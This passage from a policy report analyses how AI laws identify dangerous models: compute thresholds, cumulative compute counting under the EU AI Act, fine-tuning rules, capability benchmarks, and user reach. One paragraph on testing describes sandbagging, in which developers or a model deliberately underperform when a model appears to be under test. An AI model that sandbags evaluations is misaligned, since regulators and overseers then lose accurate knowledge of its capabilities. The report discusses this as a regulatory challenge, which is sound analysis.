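overall sensitivity = sensitivity of the compute screen × sensitivity of the evaluation among flagged dangerous models

If the screen flags 47.5% of dangerous models, as in the earlier example with an even mix of kinds, then even a perfect evaluation of the flagged models catches only 47.5% of all dangerous models. An evaluation that finds 80% of the dangerous models it examines catches 38%. Evaluation also clears harmless models that the screen flagged, which addresses the complaint that compute thresholds catch too much, but not the complaint that they catch too little.

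Supporters reply in part that regulators can change the threshold. Changing it deals with algorithmic progress, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes as the most widely discussed structural threat to compute-based rules. Heim and Koessler want regulators to consider an update at least every couple of months, far more often than California's yearly review. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* suggests that Congress could let an agency change a threshold first and take public comments afterwards. Heim and Koessler also propose a buffer of about a factor of ten to allow for post-training, which would cover much of the 5- to 20-fold gain they report, but not the top of the range.

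They also give reasons to raise the line. Experience may show that models of a certain size are harmless, society may develop better defences, or cheaper computing may bring too many small developers under the law. One option is a line that moves automatically, such as one that stays a factor of ten below the largest model in existence. It would cover the newest models, as the diffusion argument requires, but as it rose, later developers could build models with known dangerous capabilities further and further below it. To keep catching a fixed capability, the line would have to fall. Because a single line cannot both rise and fall, a regulator who relies on early warning has to accept that it will stop catching each danger as that danger spreads.

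Lowering the threshold helps even less with biological tools. To catch a model like AlphaFold, the threshold would have to be about 10^20 FLOP, which a single A100 chip performs in less than four days at its rated speed. The rule would then cover almost anyone who trains models seriously, so it would no longer be cheap to administer or limited to rich developers, which are the main advantages of a compute threshold.

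Supporters therefore rely on other laws for narrow systems. Heim and Koessler say that rules other than those for general-purpose models partly address risky low-compute models, and they think most AI requirements should not depend on compute at all. The EU Act regulates certain uses of AI, such as hiring and education, whatever the size of the model, and criminal and liability law apply regardless of compute. These laws are suited to dealing with a company whose hiring software discriminates, but they offer much less protection against someone who privately uses a design tool to make a pathogen, because courts act after the harm. Heim and Koessler themselves argue that irreversible, large-scale harm calls for measures that work in advance.

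A separate compute threshold for biological models would work in advance, but Heim and Koessler are unsure that it makes sense. There is little research on how these models improve with compute, data quality matters more for them than for general models, and the rule might be impractical because so many people could afford the training. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* adds that a regulator may struggle to verify how much of a model's training data was biological. The more promising controls apply later. Pilz and colleagues suggest restricting laboratory equipment and screening orders for synthetic DNA, which could stop someone from making a dangerous pathogen even when the knowledge is widely available. DNA screening doesn't require the regulator to know which model produced the design, so it can work where the compute threshold has failed, if the screeners can recognise new dangerous sequences.

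## Second view: count more of the computation

Some models fall below a compute threshold only because the count leaves out some of the computation used to develop them. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP to pretrain a model, 10^24 to generate extra training data, and 1.5 × 10^24 for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The pretraining compute alone is below the European threshold, but the total of 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP is above it. On the second view, regulators could catch many such models by counting all the computation that contributed to a model's capabilities.

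The European Union has worked this out in the most detail. The AI Act's 10^25 threshold applies to the "cumulative" computation used for training, and a recital (an explanatory passage at the front of the Act) lists pretraining, synthetic-data generation and fine-tuning as examples of what counts. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give rules for counting it. The guidelines don't bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

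The 2025 rules still appear to be current. According to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*, the July 2026 amendment to the AI Act left the duties for general-purpose models running as planned. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates the guidelines to April and July 2026, but the rules it describes match those of 2025.

### What goes into the total

The Commission's general rule is that a provider should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. That always includes the operations that adjust the model's parameters, whether in pretraining or later. It also includes the operations used to generate synthetic training data, even data that is later rejected, unless the data is public. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the total should include the compute used to generate all 100.

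This can matter a great deal. Take the earlier example of a student model with 30 billion active parameters, trained on a trillion tokens for 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP. If a model with 300 billion active parameters wrote those tokens, the writing took

2 × (3 × 10^11) × 10^12 = 6 × 10^23 FLOP

and the total rises to 7.8 × 10^23. If the developer generated ten trillion tokens and kept the best tenth, it rises to about 6.2 × 10^24, some 34 times the student's own training.

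When a developer builds a model from the parameters of existing ones, by averaging them or by using them as a starting point, the compute that trained those parameters counts as well. The Commission also lists what providers may leave out:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible, because nobody may be able to tell it from other public data
- evaluations and red-teaming
- research that helped only through what the staff learned from it, including failed experiments with synthetic data
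- training the teacher model used in distillation
- training auxiliary models, such as the reward model that scores attempts in reinforcement learning
- recomputing intermediate results to save memory

Some of these exclusions fit the general rule badly. A teacher model's training contributes to what its student can do, and whether to count that compute toward the student's total is a separate dispute. Excluding it is convenient, because a developer that buys answers from another company's model seldom knows how much compute trained that model. But the developer also seldom knows how many active parameters the model has, and it needs that number to calculate the compute used to generate the answers, which does count.

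The Commission uses this broad total only for the 10^25 threshold. For the 10^23 indicator of whether a model is general-purpose, it counts only compute that directly contributed to parameter updates. A model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP of parameter updates and 5 × 10^23 FLOP of private data generation therefore counts as 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP for the 10^25 threshold and 3 × 10^24 FLOP for the 10^23 indicator.

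The total can also keep growing after release. The Commission treats a model as the same model from the start of its large pretraining run to the end of its use, so later training by the same provider adds to the same count. A provider whose first estimate is below 10^25 should keep tracking the total, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. Counting later training partly weakens one advantage of compute as a first filter, which is that the developer knows the figure in advance. Companies plan pretraining runs carefully because they have to reserve the chips, but they may not decide on the later stages until they have seen how the model turned out.

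### Estimating the total

Providers can work from hardware use or from the model's architecture. The hardware formula is

C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L is the time in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, and U is utilisation, the fraction of that peak the chips actually achieved. Suppose a developer runs 2,000 chips with a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second for 60 days. At full speed they would perform about 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP. With utilisation of 30%, training compute is 3.1 × 10^24, and with 50%, which the Commission assumes in its own worked examples, it is 5.1 × 10^24. The developer can look up the number of chips and the days on an invoice, but has to measure or guess the utilisation.

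The architecture method multiplies the number of passes through the model by the operations in each pass. For some dense language models, in which every parameter is active for every token, this simplifies to 6 × parameters × tokens. The Commission's version of the formula uses total parameters, so it doesn't suit models like DeepSeek-V3, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Their providers would have to count the operations in a pass directly or use the hardware method.

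The methods can give different totals even when nobody makes a mistake. To save memory, many developers discard intermediate results during training and recompute them when needed. Recomputing a whole forward pass increases the chips' work by a third, from 6 operations per parameter and token to 8. A count of the chips' operations includes this extra work unless someone subtracts it, while the architecture formula leaves it out, as the Commission allows.

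The Commission accepts any method that the provider believes to be accurate within 30% of the reported figure. A provider could therefore honestly report anything between 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25 for a model that is over the 10^25 threshold, or up to 1.4 × 10^25 for a model that is under it. This error is small compared with the gap between leading models and hobbyists' models, but it is as large as many of the additions that a fuller count is meant to capture. In a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, part of its *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) discuss how hard it is to estimate compute for complex architectures and see a need for standard methods.

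### When a modifier becomes the provider

A fuller count is easiest to apply when one company does all the training. Often one company publishes a model and another trains it further, which raises the question of who is responsible for the result. Under the guidelines, the second company becomes the provider of the modified model only if it has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats a modification that uses more than a third of the original training compute as an indicator of such a change. A Commission spokesperson explained in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* that many European businesses modify existing models, and those making small changes shouldn't have to carry all the obligations.

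A base model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP is general-purpose but below the systemic-risk line. A company that modifies it becomes a provider if the further training uses more than a third of that compute, or 10^24 FLOP, so adding 9 × 10^23 FLOP is not enough. A company that adds 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP becomes a provider and must document its modification, summarise the data it used and have a copyright policy for that data. Its model's total is 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, so the Act still does not presume systemic risk. A company that adds 8 × 10^24 FLOP also becomes a provider, and because the base model's training compute counts, its model's total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and the Act presumes systemic risk.

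If the original model already poses systemic risk, a company that passes the one-third mark also takes on the systemic-risk duties for the modified model, because the Commission presumes that the modified model has high-impact capabilities too.

The Commission chose a fraction because the same training data takes more compute on a larger model. Training on 100 billion tokens takes 6 × 10^21 FLOP with 10 billion parameters and 6 × 10^22 with 100 billion. Under a fixed threshold, these would count as very different modifications, although the data is the same. A fraction accounts for the difference in model size, but it tracks danger much less well. A company may change what a model can do by fine-tuning it on a small, well-chosen set of dangerous material, using far less than a third of the original compute. The Commission concedes that few modifications may meet the criterion at present and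 calls it primarily forward-looking.

*A framework to categorise modified general-purpose AI models as new models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to judge how much a modification changed a model's behaviour. A regulator can compare the capabilities or individual answers of the two versions directly, or rely on proxies such as the compute and data used in fine-tuning. The one-third rule is one such proxy. Direct comparison would catch a small modification with a large effect, but only if someone tests the right capabilities.

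If the modifier doesn't know how much compute the base model took, the Commission first expects it to make an estimate, which is feasible if the original developer has published the number of parameters and tokens. If it can't estimate the compute, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 if it does not. For the 3 × 10^24 model, this lowers the cutoff by a factor of 30. A company that adds 10^23 FLOP to that model, about 3% of the original compute, becomes a provider only if it can't determine how much compute the original took.

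The fallback therefore usually covers too much, but it can also cover too little. If the Commission had designated the 3 × 10^24 model as posing systemic risk despite its modest compute, the fallback would be 3.3 × 10^24, more than three times the proper cutoff. Requiring the original developer to state its training compute would remove both errors.

### Fine-tuning in the Californian bills

California's SB 53, like the New York and Illinois laws, counts compute from the original training run and from any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications" that the developer applies to a preceding foundation model. This is broader than a pretraining count but much less detailed than the European rules. The clause sets no numerical threshold for "material" and doesn't mention synthetic data. A developer that uses 10^25 FLOP to generate private training data should count it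 in Europe but could reasonably leave it out in California.

An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, treated fine-tuning differently. Its final text defined a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have produced a new covered model. Lighter fine-tuning would have produced only a "covered model derivative", as *The Role of Compute Thresholds* explains. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

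SB 1047's figure was a fixed number of operations, equal to 30% of the compute for a base model of 10^26 operations, close to the Commission's third, but only 3% for a base model of 10^27. The larger difference was in how the bill treated base models below the line. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, read the bill as ignoring fine-tuning unless the starting model was already covered. On that reading, no amount of fine-tuning on the 3 × 10^24 base would have counted. SB 53 removed this restriction by adding the compute for fine-tuning to that for the original training, even when the base model is below the line.

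### Proposed rules for fine-tuning and expansion

Pistillo and Villalobos, writing mainly about the since-revoked American executive order, recommended that fine-tuning count towards the threshold only when it exceeds 15% of the compute used to train the model, in one round or several combined. They considered it impractical to count all fine-tuning, because most of it is very small and there are so many modified models. At the end of 2024, Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama alone. They also think it undesirable to count training that only aligns a model with human preferences.

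The 15% comes from a calculation about the smallest improvement anyone could reliably detect. Pistillo and Villalobos use data from the *Chinchilla* paper of 2022, in which DeepMind researchers measured how a language model's prediction error falls as training compute grows. They take the random variation in that error to be about 1%, so an improvement has to be about 2% before one can be confident that it is real. Error falls with compute raised to the power 0.15, so the extra compute needed, x, as a fraction of the original, satisfies

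(1 + x)^(−0.15) = 0.98

which gives x ≈ 0.144, or 14.4%, and they round up to 15%. By the same formula, a modification at the Commission's one-third mark would reduce error by about 4%.

The derivation assumes that fine-tuning improves a model the way more pretraining does. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves give reasons to doubt this. They plot three families of fine-tuned models, one of them trained for mathematics, as evidence that fine-tuning can greatly improve performance on narrow tasks. In all three, fine-tuning took less than 10% of the training compute, so their 15% rule would count none of it. They also cite a technique that drastically improved a language model's performance with between 0.1% and 1% of its pretraining compute. A general measure like prediction error can barely change while one skill improves a lot, and a regulator worried about weapons or hacking cares about particular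 skills. The 15% rule is better suited to recognising when fine-tuning is effectively pretraining.

The rules differ widely in the smallest modification they would notice on the 3 × 10^24 base:

| Rule | Smallest modification that counts | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, base compute known | More than 10^24 FLOP | Modifier becomes a provider |
| European Commission, base compute unknown | More than 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Modifier becomes a provider |
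| Pistillo and Villalobos | More than 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP | Modification joins the model's total |
| California SB 53 | Any "material" modification by the developer | Modification joins the model's total |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | None, because the base is below 10^26 | None |

In a model expansion, a developer enlarges a trained model by adding parameters and then continues training, so the larger model doesn't start from nothing. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators in the United States and the EU take expansion into account and allow for a compute saving of 20% to 76%. One way to apply this is to ask what the model would have cost from scratch:

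equivalent compute = actual compute ÷ (1 − saving)

If a developer spends 4 × 10^24 FLOP on an expanded model, the equivalent without the savings from expansion is 5 × 10^24 FLOP if expansion saves 20%, and 1.7 × 10^25 if it saves 76%. The European threshold lies between these two figures, so the percentage the regulator chooses would decide whether the model exceeds it. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that current estimates of savings come from experiments that were not designed to measure them, and call for more research.

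An adjustment like this also changes the number from a cumulative total of work performed, which an inspector can check against logs and invoices, to an estimate of equivalent work that nobody performed. The same is true of the further proposals to adjust for distillation and to count inference.

### What a fuller total recovers

How many misses a cumulative total recovers depends on how large the added stages are. If they add a fraction a to pretraining compute, the European line newly catches models whose pretraining compute was between

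10^25 ÷ (1 + a) and 10^25

With the 14% addition from the earlier DeepSeek-V3 example, the lower end is 8.8 × 10^24. If the later stages use as much compute as pretraining, it is 5 × 10^24. DeepSeek-V3, at 3.3 × 10^24, would be flagged only if its later stages used about twice as much compute as its pretraining. Reinforcement learning is the stage most likely to grow that much, provided regulators agree to count the compute used on the model's unsuccessful attempts. A fuller count therefore flags models just below the threshold, and it will flag more of them if developers shift more of their compute into post-training.

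Counting more of the computation would still not flag the models furthest below the threshold. AlphaFold's training used 10^20 FLOP, five orders of magnitude too little, and including uncounted stages of training would not make up the difference. A cumulative total also leaves out the computation users use after release.

Counting more stages also raises the totals of harmless models. If a new rule raised every model's total by 25%, the effect would be the same as keeping the old count and lowering the threshold from 10^25 to 8 × 10^24 FLOP. A fuller count improves on a lower threshold only if it adds more operations to the totals of dangerous models than to those of harmless ones, and often it won't. Using 10^24 FLOP to train a model to refuse dangerous requests raises its total as much as using 10^24 FLOP to train it to break into computers. A developer with a poor data generator, who needs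 100 samples to get 10 good ones, adds five times as much to the total as one who gets 10 good ones out of 20.

Shared work causes a different distortion. A private data set that took 10^24 FLOP to generate adds 10^24 FLOP to the total of every model trained on it, so the totals for five such models include 5 × 10^24 FLOP for work done once. That is defensible for screening each model by the compute that went into it, but a regulator couldn't add the totals to find out how much compute a company had used. If the same data were public, none of the five totals would include the compute used to generate it, although the models would learn the same things from it.

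When a developer merges models that share a base, the base's training compute can be counted more than once. Suppose a developer makes four variants of the 3 × 10^24 FLOP base, trains each for another 10^23 FLOP, and averages their parameters. Adding the four complete totals gives 1.24 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the European threshold. Counting the shared base once gives the compute actually used, 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is about a third of the threshold. The Commission tells providers to include the compute behind merged parameters but does not specify how to treat a shared base.

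The Commission has already had to raise a threshold that would have covered too many small models. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the consultation draft suggested 10^22 FLOP as the sign of a general-purpose model. The Commission raised this to 10^23 after concluding that its examples below that level, trained by academic groups and research non-profits, were unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover.

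A provider whose model exceeds the higher threshold can contest the classification if it thinks the model is harmless. It must show that the model doesn't match the most advanced models, and it must still meet its duties while the Commission decides. Existing or planned safeguards are not grounds for an exemption. The Commission considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold, its actual or forecast benchmark scores, and other evidence of its capabilities.

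## Third view: designate models by capability and reach

Proponents of the third view think regulators should start by asking what a model can do, and should also ask how many people use it. In Europe, a provider already has to argue about its model's capabilities if it contests the model's classification. Sara Hooker, who led Cohere's research lab, made the case for this view in a 2024 essay, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) turned her argument into advice for policymakers. Cohere sells language models, so it has an interest in how lawmakers write these rules.

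### Hooker's and Cohere's case

A compute threshold rests on the assumptions that training compute predicts capability and that capability predicts risk. Cohere disputes both. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a system that recognised cats in images, and a year later researchers solved the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips. Cleaner data, fine-tuning, distillation and access to tools can improve a model without necessarily using more training compute. Cohere also points to small models that outperform large ones, such as Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which beats Falcon with 180 billion.

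That last comparison is weaker than it looks, because it compares parameter counts rather than training operations. By the formula C ≈ 6ND, an 8-billion-parameter model takes as much compute as a 180-billion-parameter one if its developer trains it on 22.5 times as many tokens. Newer models also benefit from better algorithms, but a lower threshold can allow for that. The examples of distillation and tool use are stronger evidence against compute thresholds, because the way the thresholds are defined makes them miss such cases.

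On the second link, Cohere argues that risk also depends on the training data, safety training and where people use the model. A model that searches a historical archive can do less harm than a similar one that summarises hospital patients' notes. This is a fair criticism of compute thresholds, but it also applies to capability tests, because the two models could get the same scores.

Cohere suggests giving more scrutiny to models in the top percentiles of regularly updated benchmarks, with separate rankings for different types of model, such as language and code models. It would combine this with other measures, such as the number of people a model may affect, and accepts that compute could remain one of them. A percentile rule adjusts as the technology improves, but it always flags the same share of models. If regulators examine the top 5% of 1,000 models, they examine 50, whether 5 are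 dangerous or 200. If hobbyists publish another 1,000 weak models, the rule flags 100, although no model has become more dangerous.

### Capability as the legal test

European law already classifies models by capability. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", judged with suitable technical tools such as benchmarks. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. Training compute above 10^25 FLOP creates only a presumption that a model has them. A model also qualifies if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The three American state laws have no such alternative, so they don't cover a model trained with less than 10^26 operations, however capable it is.

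The European Commission's *Article 52* ties the duty to notify to high-impact capabilities rather than compute. Read literally, it would oblige a provider to report any model that matches the most capable ones, even if it was trained with only 10^24 FLOP. However, in its answers to common questions, the Commission states that it does not expect providers of models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP to notify it or meet the safety and security duties unless it has designated their model. Below that threshold, the capability test therefore has practical effect only when the Commission designates a model.

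The compute threshold thus determines who bears the burden of proof. The provider of a model above it must show that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, or the classification stands. If a model falls below the threshold, the Commission must find it, gather the evidence and justify a decision.

The definition also compares a model with the most advanced models of its time, which could exclude the kinds of system a compute screen misses. Suppose that a leading model in 2027 can help an attacker break into a power company's network, and that a distilled model can do the same in 2029. The distilled model may be more dangerous, because more people can afford to run it. But it would be well behind the most advanced models of 2029, so it might not have high-impact capabilities in the Act's sense. To designate it, the Commission would probably have to argue that its impact was equivalent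 to that of a model with those capabilities.

### The criteria in Annex XIII

According to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, the Commission should base designation on an overall assessment of the seven criteria in Annex XIII. These criteria differ greatly in how much they help with the four kinds of system.

| Criterion | Which of the four kinds it could catch | Evidence a regulator would need |
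|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | None reliably, since distilled models and design tools are often small | The model's files or technical documentation |
| Quality or size of the training data | Distilled models and biological tools; perhaps models improved by reinforcement learning, if training tasks count as data | Records of where the data came from, including any teacher model |
| Training compute, or its cost, duration or energy use | Only models of these kinds that come close to the line | Training logs and invoices |
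| Types of input and output | General-purpose models that also handle biological sequences, which the annex gives as an example | The model's specification and trials with biological data |
| Benchmarks and evaluations, including autonomy and access to tools | Distilled models, models improved by reinforcement learning, and models with heavy inference if testers allow enough computation | Capability tests with the tools and computing budget stated |
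| Reach among businesses, presumed high at 10,000 registered business users in the EU | Popular models of any kind | The provider's customer records |
| Number of registered end users | Popular models of any kind | Account records, which leave out people who run downloaded copies |

The evaluation criterion is the most useful because it is the only one that measures what the model can do. The Commission also states in its answers to common questions that a model's autonomy or tool use can be decisive in a designation. This partly addresses the complaint in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) that the Act regulates "models" while the risk may increasingly come from systems and agents built around them. A tool that only designs proteins is too narrow to count as a general-purpose model, so the Commission could not designate it on any of the seven grounds, even though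 the criterion on inputs and outputs seems written for biology.

The law's two presumptions differ in strength. Passing 10^25 FLOP classifies a model unless its provider successfully objects. Passing 10,000 business users establishes only that the model has a high impact on the EU's internal market, which is one of the criteria the Commission considers. The annex gives the criteria no weights, so the Commission can respond to an unusual model, but a developer below the compute threshold cannot calculate in advance whether its model will be designated.

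### One model through the procedure

Alder, a hypothetical company, plans to train a language model using a cumulative 4 × 10^24 FLOP, or 40% of the European threshold. It trains the model partly on a stronger model's answers and finishes with a short stage of reinforcement learning on computer-security tasks. Alder treats the model as general-purpose because its compute exceeds the 10^23 FLOP indicator, and meets the basic documentation and copyright duties. Alder does not notify the Commission and has no duty to test for systemic risk.

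Alder sells access to the finished model, and 6,000 EU businesses register to use it. Two months later, university researchers give the model hacking tools and many attempts at each task, and find that it breaks into test networks about as often as the leading models do. A member of the Act's scientific panel reads their results. ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026) reported in June that the panel's 60 independent experts had been appointed for two-year terms.

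Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It must have reason to suspect that the model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions of Article 51. The alert must set out the facts and reasons and give the provider's point of contact. A contact is easy to find for Alder, but could be hard to find for an anonymous person who has modified a downloaded model and put it online.

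The Commission can use its powers to investigate after informing the board of member states' representatives. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that, since 2 August 2026, those powers have included evaluating models, restricting access to them and fining providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The Commission can also act on its own initiative, without an alert.

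The Commission then weighs the criteria. Alder's compute and parameter count are modest, and it has fewer than 10,000 business users, but its hacking results and skill with tools count in favour of designation. If the Commission's own tests confirm the researchers' findings, it could reasonably conclude that Alder's capabilities are equivalent to those of the leading models. The provider would then take on the systemic-risk duties. It could ask for a reassessment only after six months, and only with new, detailed and objective reasons. If the Commission upheld the designation, the provider would have to wait another six months to ask again.

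If Alder had used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, it would have had to notify the Commission itself, possibly before training ended. With 4 × 10^24 FLOP, the process depends on outside researchers publishing their results and on a panel member noticing them. Articles 52 and 90 set no deadline for the panel to send an alert or for the Commission to decide. A delay would be much more serious if Alder had published the model's parameters, because a later designation would not remove the copies people had already downloaded.

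### Designations so far

The Commission does not appear to have designated any model below 10^25 FLOP by October 2026. Article 52 requires it to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade secrets, so a designation should normally become public. The lack of designations is weak evidence about whether designation works, since the panel and the enforcement powers are only a few months old.

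At the end of August 2026, the Commission sent requests for information about safety and security measures. In October it was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Commission has not named the companies, and a request does not mean that a company has broken the law or that its model will be designated.

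The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) reported that on 31 August 2026 the Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under a different law, the Digital Services Act. The threshold for that designation is 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI had declared about 159.1 million for ChatGPT's search function, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. The decision concerned a service and its users, not the training or capability of the model behind it. It shows that regulators can apply a reach threshold when companies have to count and publish their users.

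### Measuring capability

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) suggests scoring models' "high-impact capabilities" with a basket of existing benchmarks. The candidate benchmarks cover general knowledge, graduate-level science, competition mathematics, programming and machine-learning engineering. The Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, published the proposal, but outside experts wrote it and it is not Commission policy.

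To combine the scores they use principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combinations of scores along which models differ most. An earlier study they build on found that three such combinations accounted for 97% of the variation between models, which suggests that most benchmarks partly measure the same few underlying abilities. The regulator then compares a model's weighted score with that of a chosen reference model:

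score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here s₁ to sₙ are the benchmark scores and w₁ to wₙ their weights. A model counts as having high-impact capabilities if its score reaches the reference model's.

Suppose four benchmarks, for knowledge, science, mathematics and programming, have weights of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. If the reference model scores 72, 50, 55 and 90, its total is 65.6. Alder's model scores 70, 55, 60 and 90, for a total of 67.5, and qualifies. A third model, trained narrowly for programming, scores 45, 30, 40 and 95. Its total is only 49.5, although it could be the most useful of the three to someone writing malicious software.

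Hobbhahn and colleagues recognise that a basket measures only the skills its benchmarks test, and warn that coding benchmarks would not help in assessing biological capabilities. To save work, they propose testing in tiers, so that a model with a poor result on an individual benchmark needs no further tests. This would clear most harmless models with little testing, but it would also clear the narrow programming model early. A regulator concerned about weapons or hacking would need separate tests and thresholds for each.

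The choice of reference model matters as much as the weights. Hobbhahn and colleagues use OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, as an illustration and leave the actual choice to the regulator. A fixed reference would keep flagging models that reach a known level of capability, including the distilled model of 2029, but each year it would also flag more models that are far behind the frontier. Replacing the reference with the newest leading model would follow the Act's definition more closely, but it would stop flagging models that only match the older reference.

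Benchmarks also become less useful for telling models apart as models improve. When the leading models score 98% and middling ones 96%, the gap may be no larger than the share of questions that contain errors. Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore want experts to help update the benchmarks, the threshold and the testing procedure every six months. Frequent updates keep the test informative, but a change in the benchmarks could then make an unchanged model pass or fail.

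### Effort and honesty in testing

A capability score is partly a measure of the tester's effort. Suppose that a model succeeds at a hacking task in 1% of independent attempts. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − 0.99^k

That is 1% for a single attempt, about 10% for ten and about 63% for a hundred. If a law applied once a model "can" do the task, whoever chose the number of attempts would decide whether the model was covered. Regulators would have to fix the number of attempts, the tools and the computing budget, much as the Commission's guidelines fix which operations count as training compute. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose publishing a detailed procedure if providers are to assess their own models. A small standard budget would miss models that become dangerous only with a lot of inference compute, while a large one would make every test expensive.

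Developers who want to avoid extra duties also have a reason to score badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. On general benchmarks, they also have a strong commercial reason to score well, because they advertise high scores. A company that told customers its model matched the leaders would find it awkward to tell the Commission something different. This protection is weakest for the most dangerous capabilities, such as designing pathogens, because few customers choose a model for them. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that regulators might use private benchmarks, which stop developers from training on the questions but do not stop a model from underperforming when it appears to be under test.

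### What reach adds

In a second study for the Joint Research Centre, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model, through an app or through software that connects to it. They propose that providers above certain sizes report monthly user counts.

The harm they have in mind is gradual. If a chatbot tends to argue against regulating AI, it may slightly influence each person who asks about it, and with millions of users this could affect public debate even if the model isn't especially capable. Röttger and colleagues think such harms are almost certainly happening already, but that reach alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe.

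Reach is therefore a poor guide to most of the dangers that the four kinds of system pose. Someone planning to make a pathogen needs one copy of a suitable tool, and that tool may have only a few dozen users. The criterion would help most with distilled models, which are cheap to run and so may become very popular. Even then, the provider of an open-weight model cannot count the people who run downloaded copies on their own computers.

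### When to test, and which models

Capability tests come too late for duties that apply during training, such as protecting the model from theft, so there is good reason to keep a compute threshold for those duties. Predicting capabilities in advance would help, but Hobbhahn and colleagues describe doing so from scaling laws as "still elusive". The delay matters less for duties that begin at release, as long as regulators require the tests before then, which nobody did in Alder's case.

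Deciding which models to test is harder. Caputo argued in January 2025 that the 10^25 threshold would matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because the AI Office has scarce resources and the threshold gives it a clear cutoff. This cutoff works while a few well-known companies make all the leading models, but it becomes less reliable as more developers reach the frontier by methods other than large-scale pretraining.

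The staffing figures support him. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people in July 2026. If evaluating a model takes two people six weeks, and all 36 work only on evaluations for 48 weeks a year, the unit can evaluate 144 models a year. That is fewer than the 165 models projected to be above the European threshold by the end of 2028, and it leaves no time for models below the threshold.

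In the earlier example with an even mix of kinds, the compute screen alone caught 47.5% of dangerous models. Suppose that the panel and the AI Office also notice 30% of the half that are not large pretrained models, and that evaluations confirm the danger in 80% of those. Overall sensitivity becomes

0.475 + 0.5 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.595

Perfect evaluations would raise this only to 0.625. Noticing twice as many of the models, with the same evaluations, would raise it to 0.715. In this example, the Commission would gain more from finding suspicious models than from testing them better. Testing some unflagged models at random would help, and so would better reporting by outside researchers.

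The Commission could also ask every provider of a general-purpose model to run a short standard test and submit the results. That would move most of the work from its 36 evaluators to the companies, and the Commission might have learned of Alder's model before release. But it would need a simple way to tell which providers had to take part, and its main indicator that a model is general-purpose is 10^23 FLOP of training compute. Selecting providers by revenue would avoid relying on compute but would leave out small companies like Alder.

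## Fourth view: regulate large developers and lower the compute line for them

A law can regulate large developers instead of individual models. It can then cover all of a developer's models, including small ones that no compute line would flag. The policy analyst Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan have made the fullest case for this approach, which they call entity-based regulation. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has proposed combining a test of company size with a lower compute line. Neither version would cover small companies like Alder.

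### The case for selecting companies

Ball had earlier questioned compute lines in *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an essay he wrote for Hyperdimensional soon after OpenAI released its o1 reasoning models in September 2024. He argued that legislators would have to keep raising a fixed line to spare start-ups as compute gets cheaper, and would then miss capable models that developers had trained more efficiently. He also expected developers to get better at splitting one training run among several data centres. A rule that made each data centre report large customers could then miss the run, because no single site would host enough of it.

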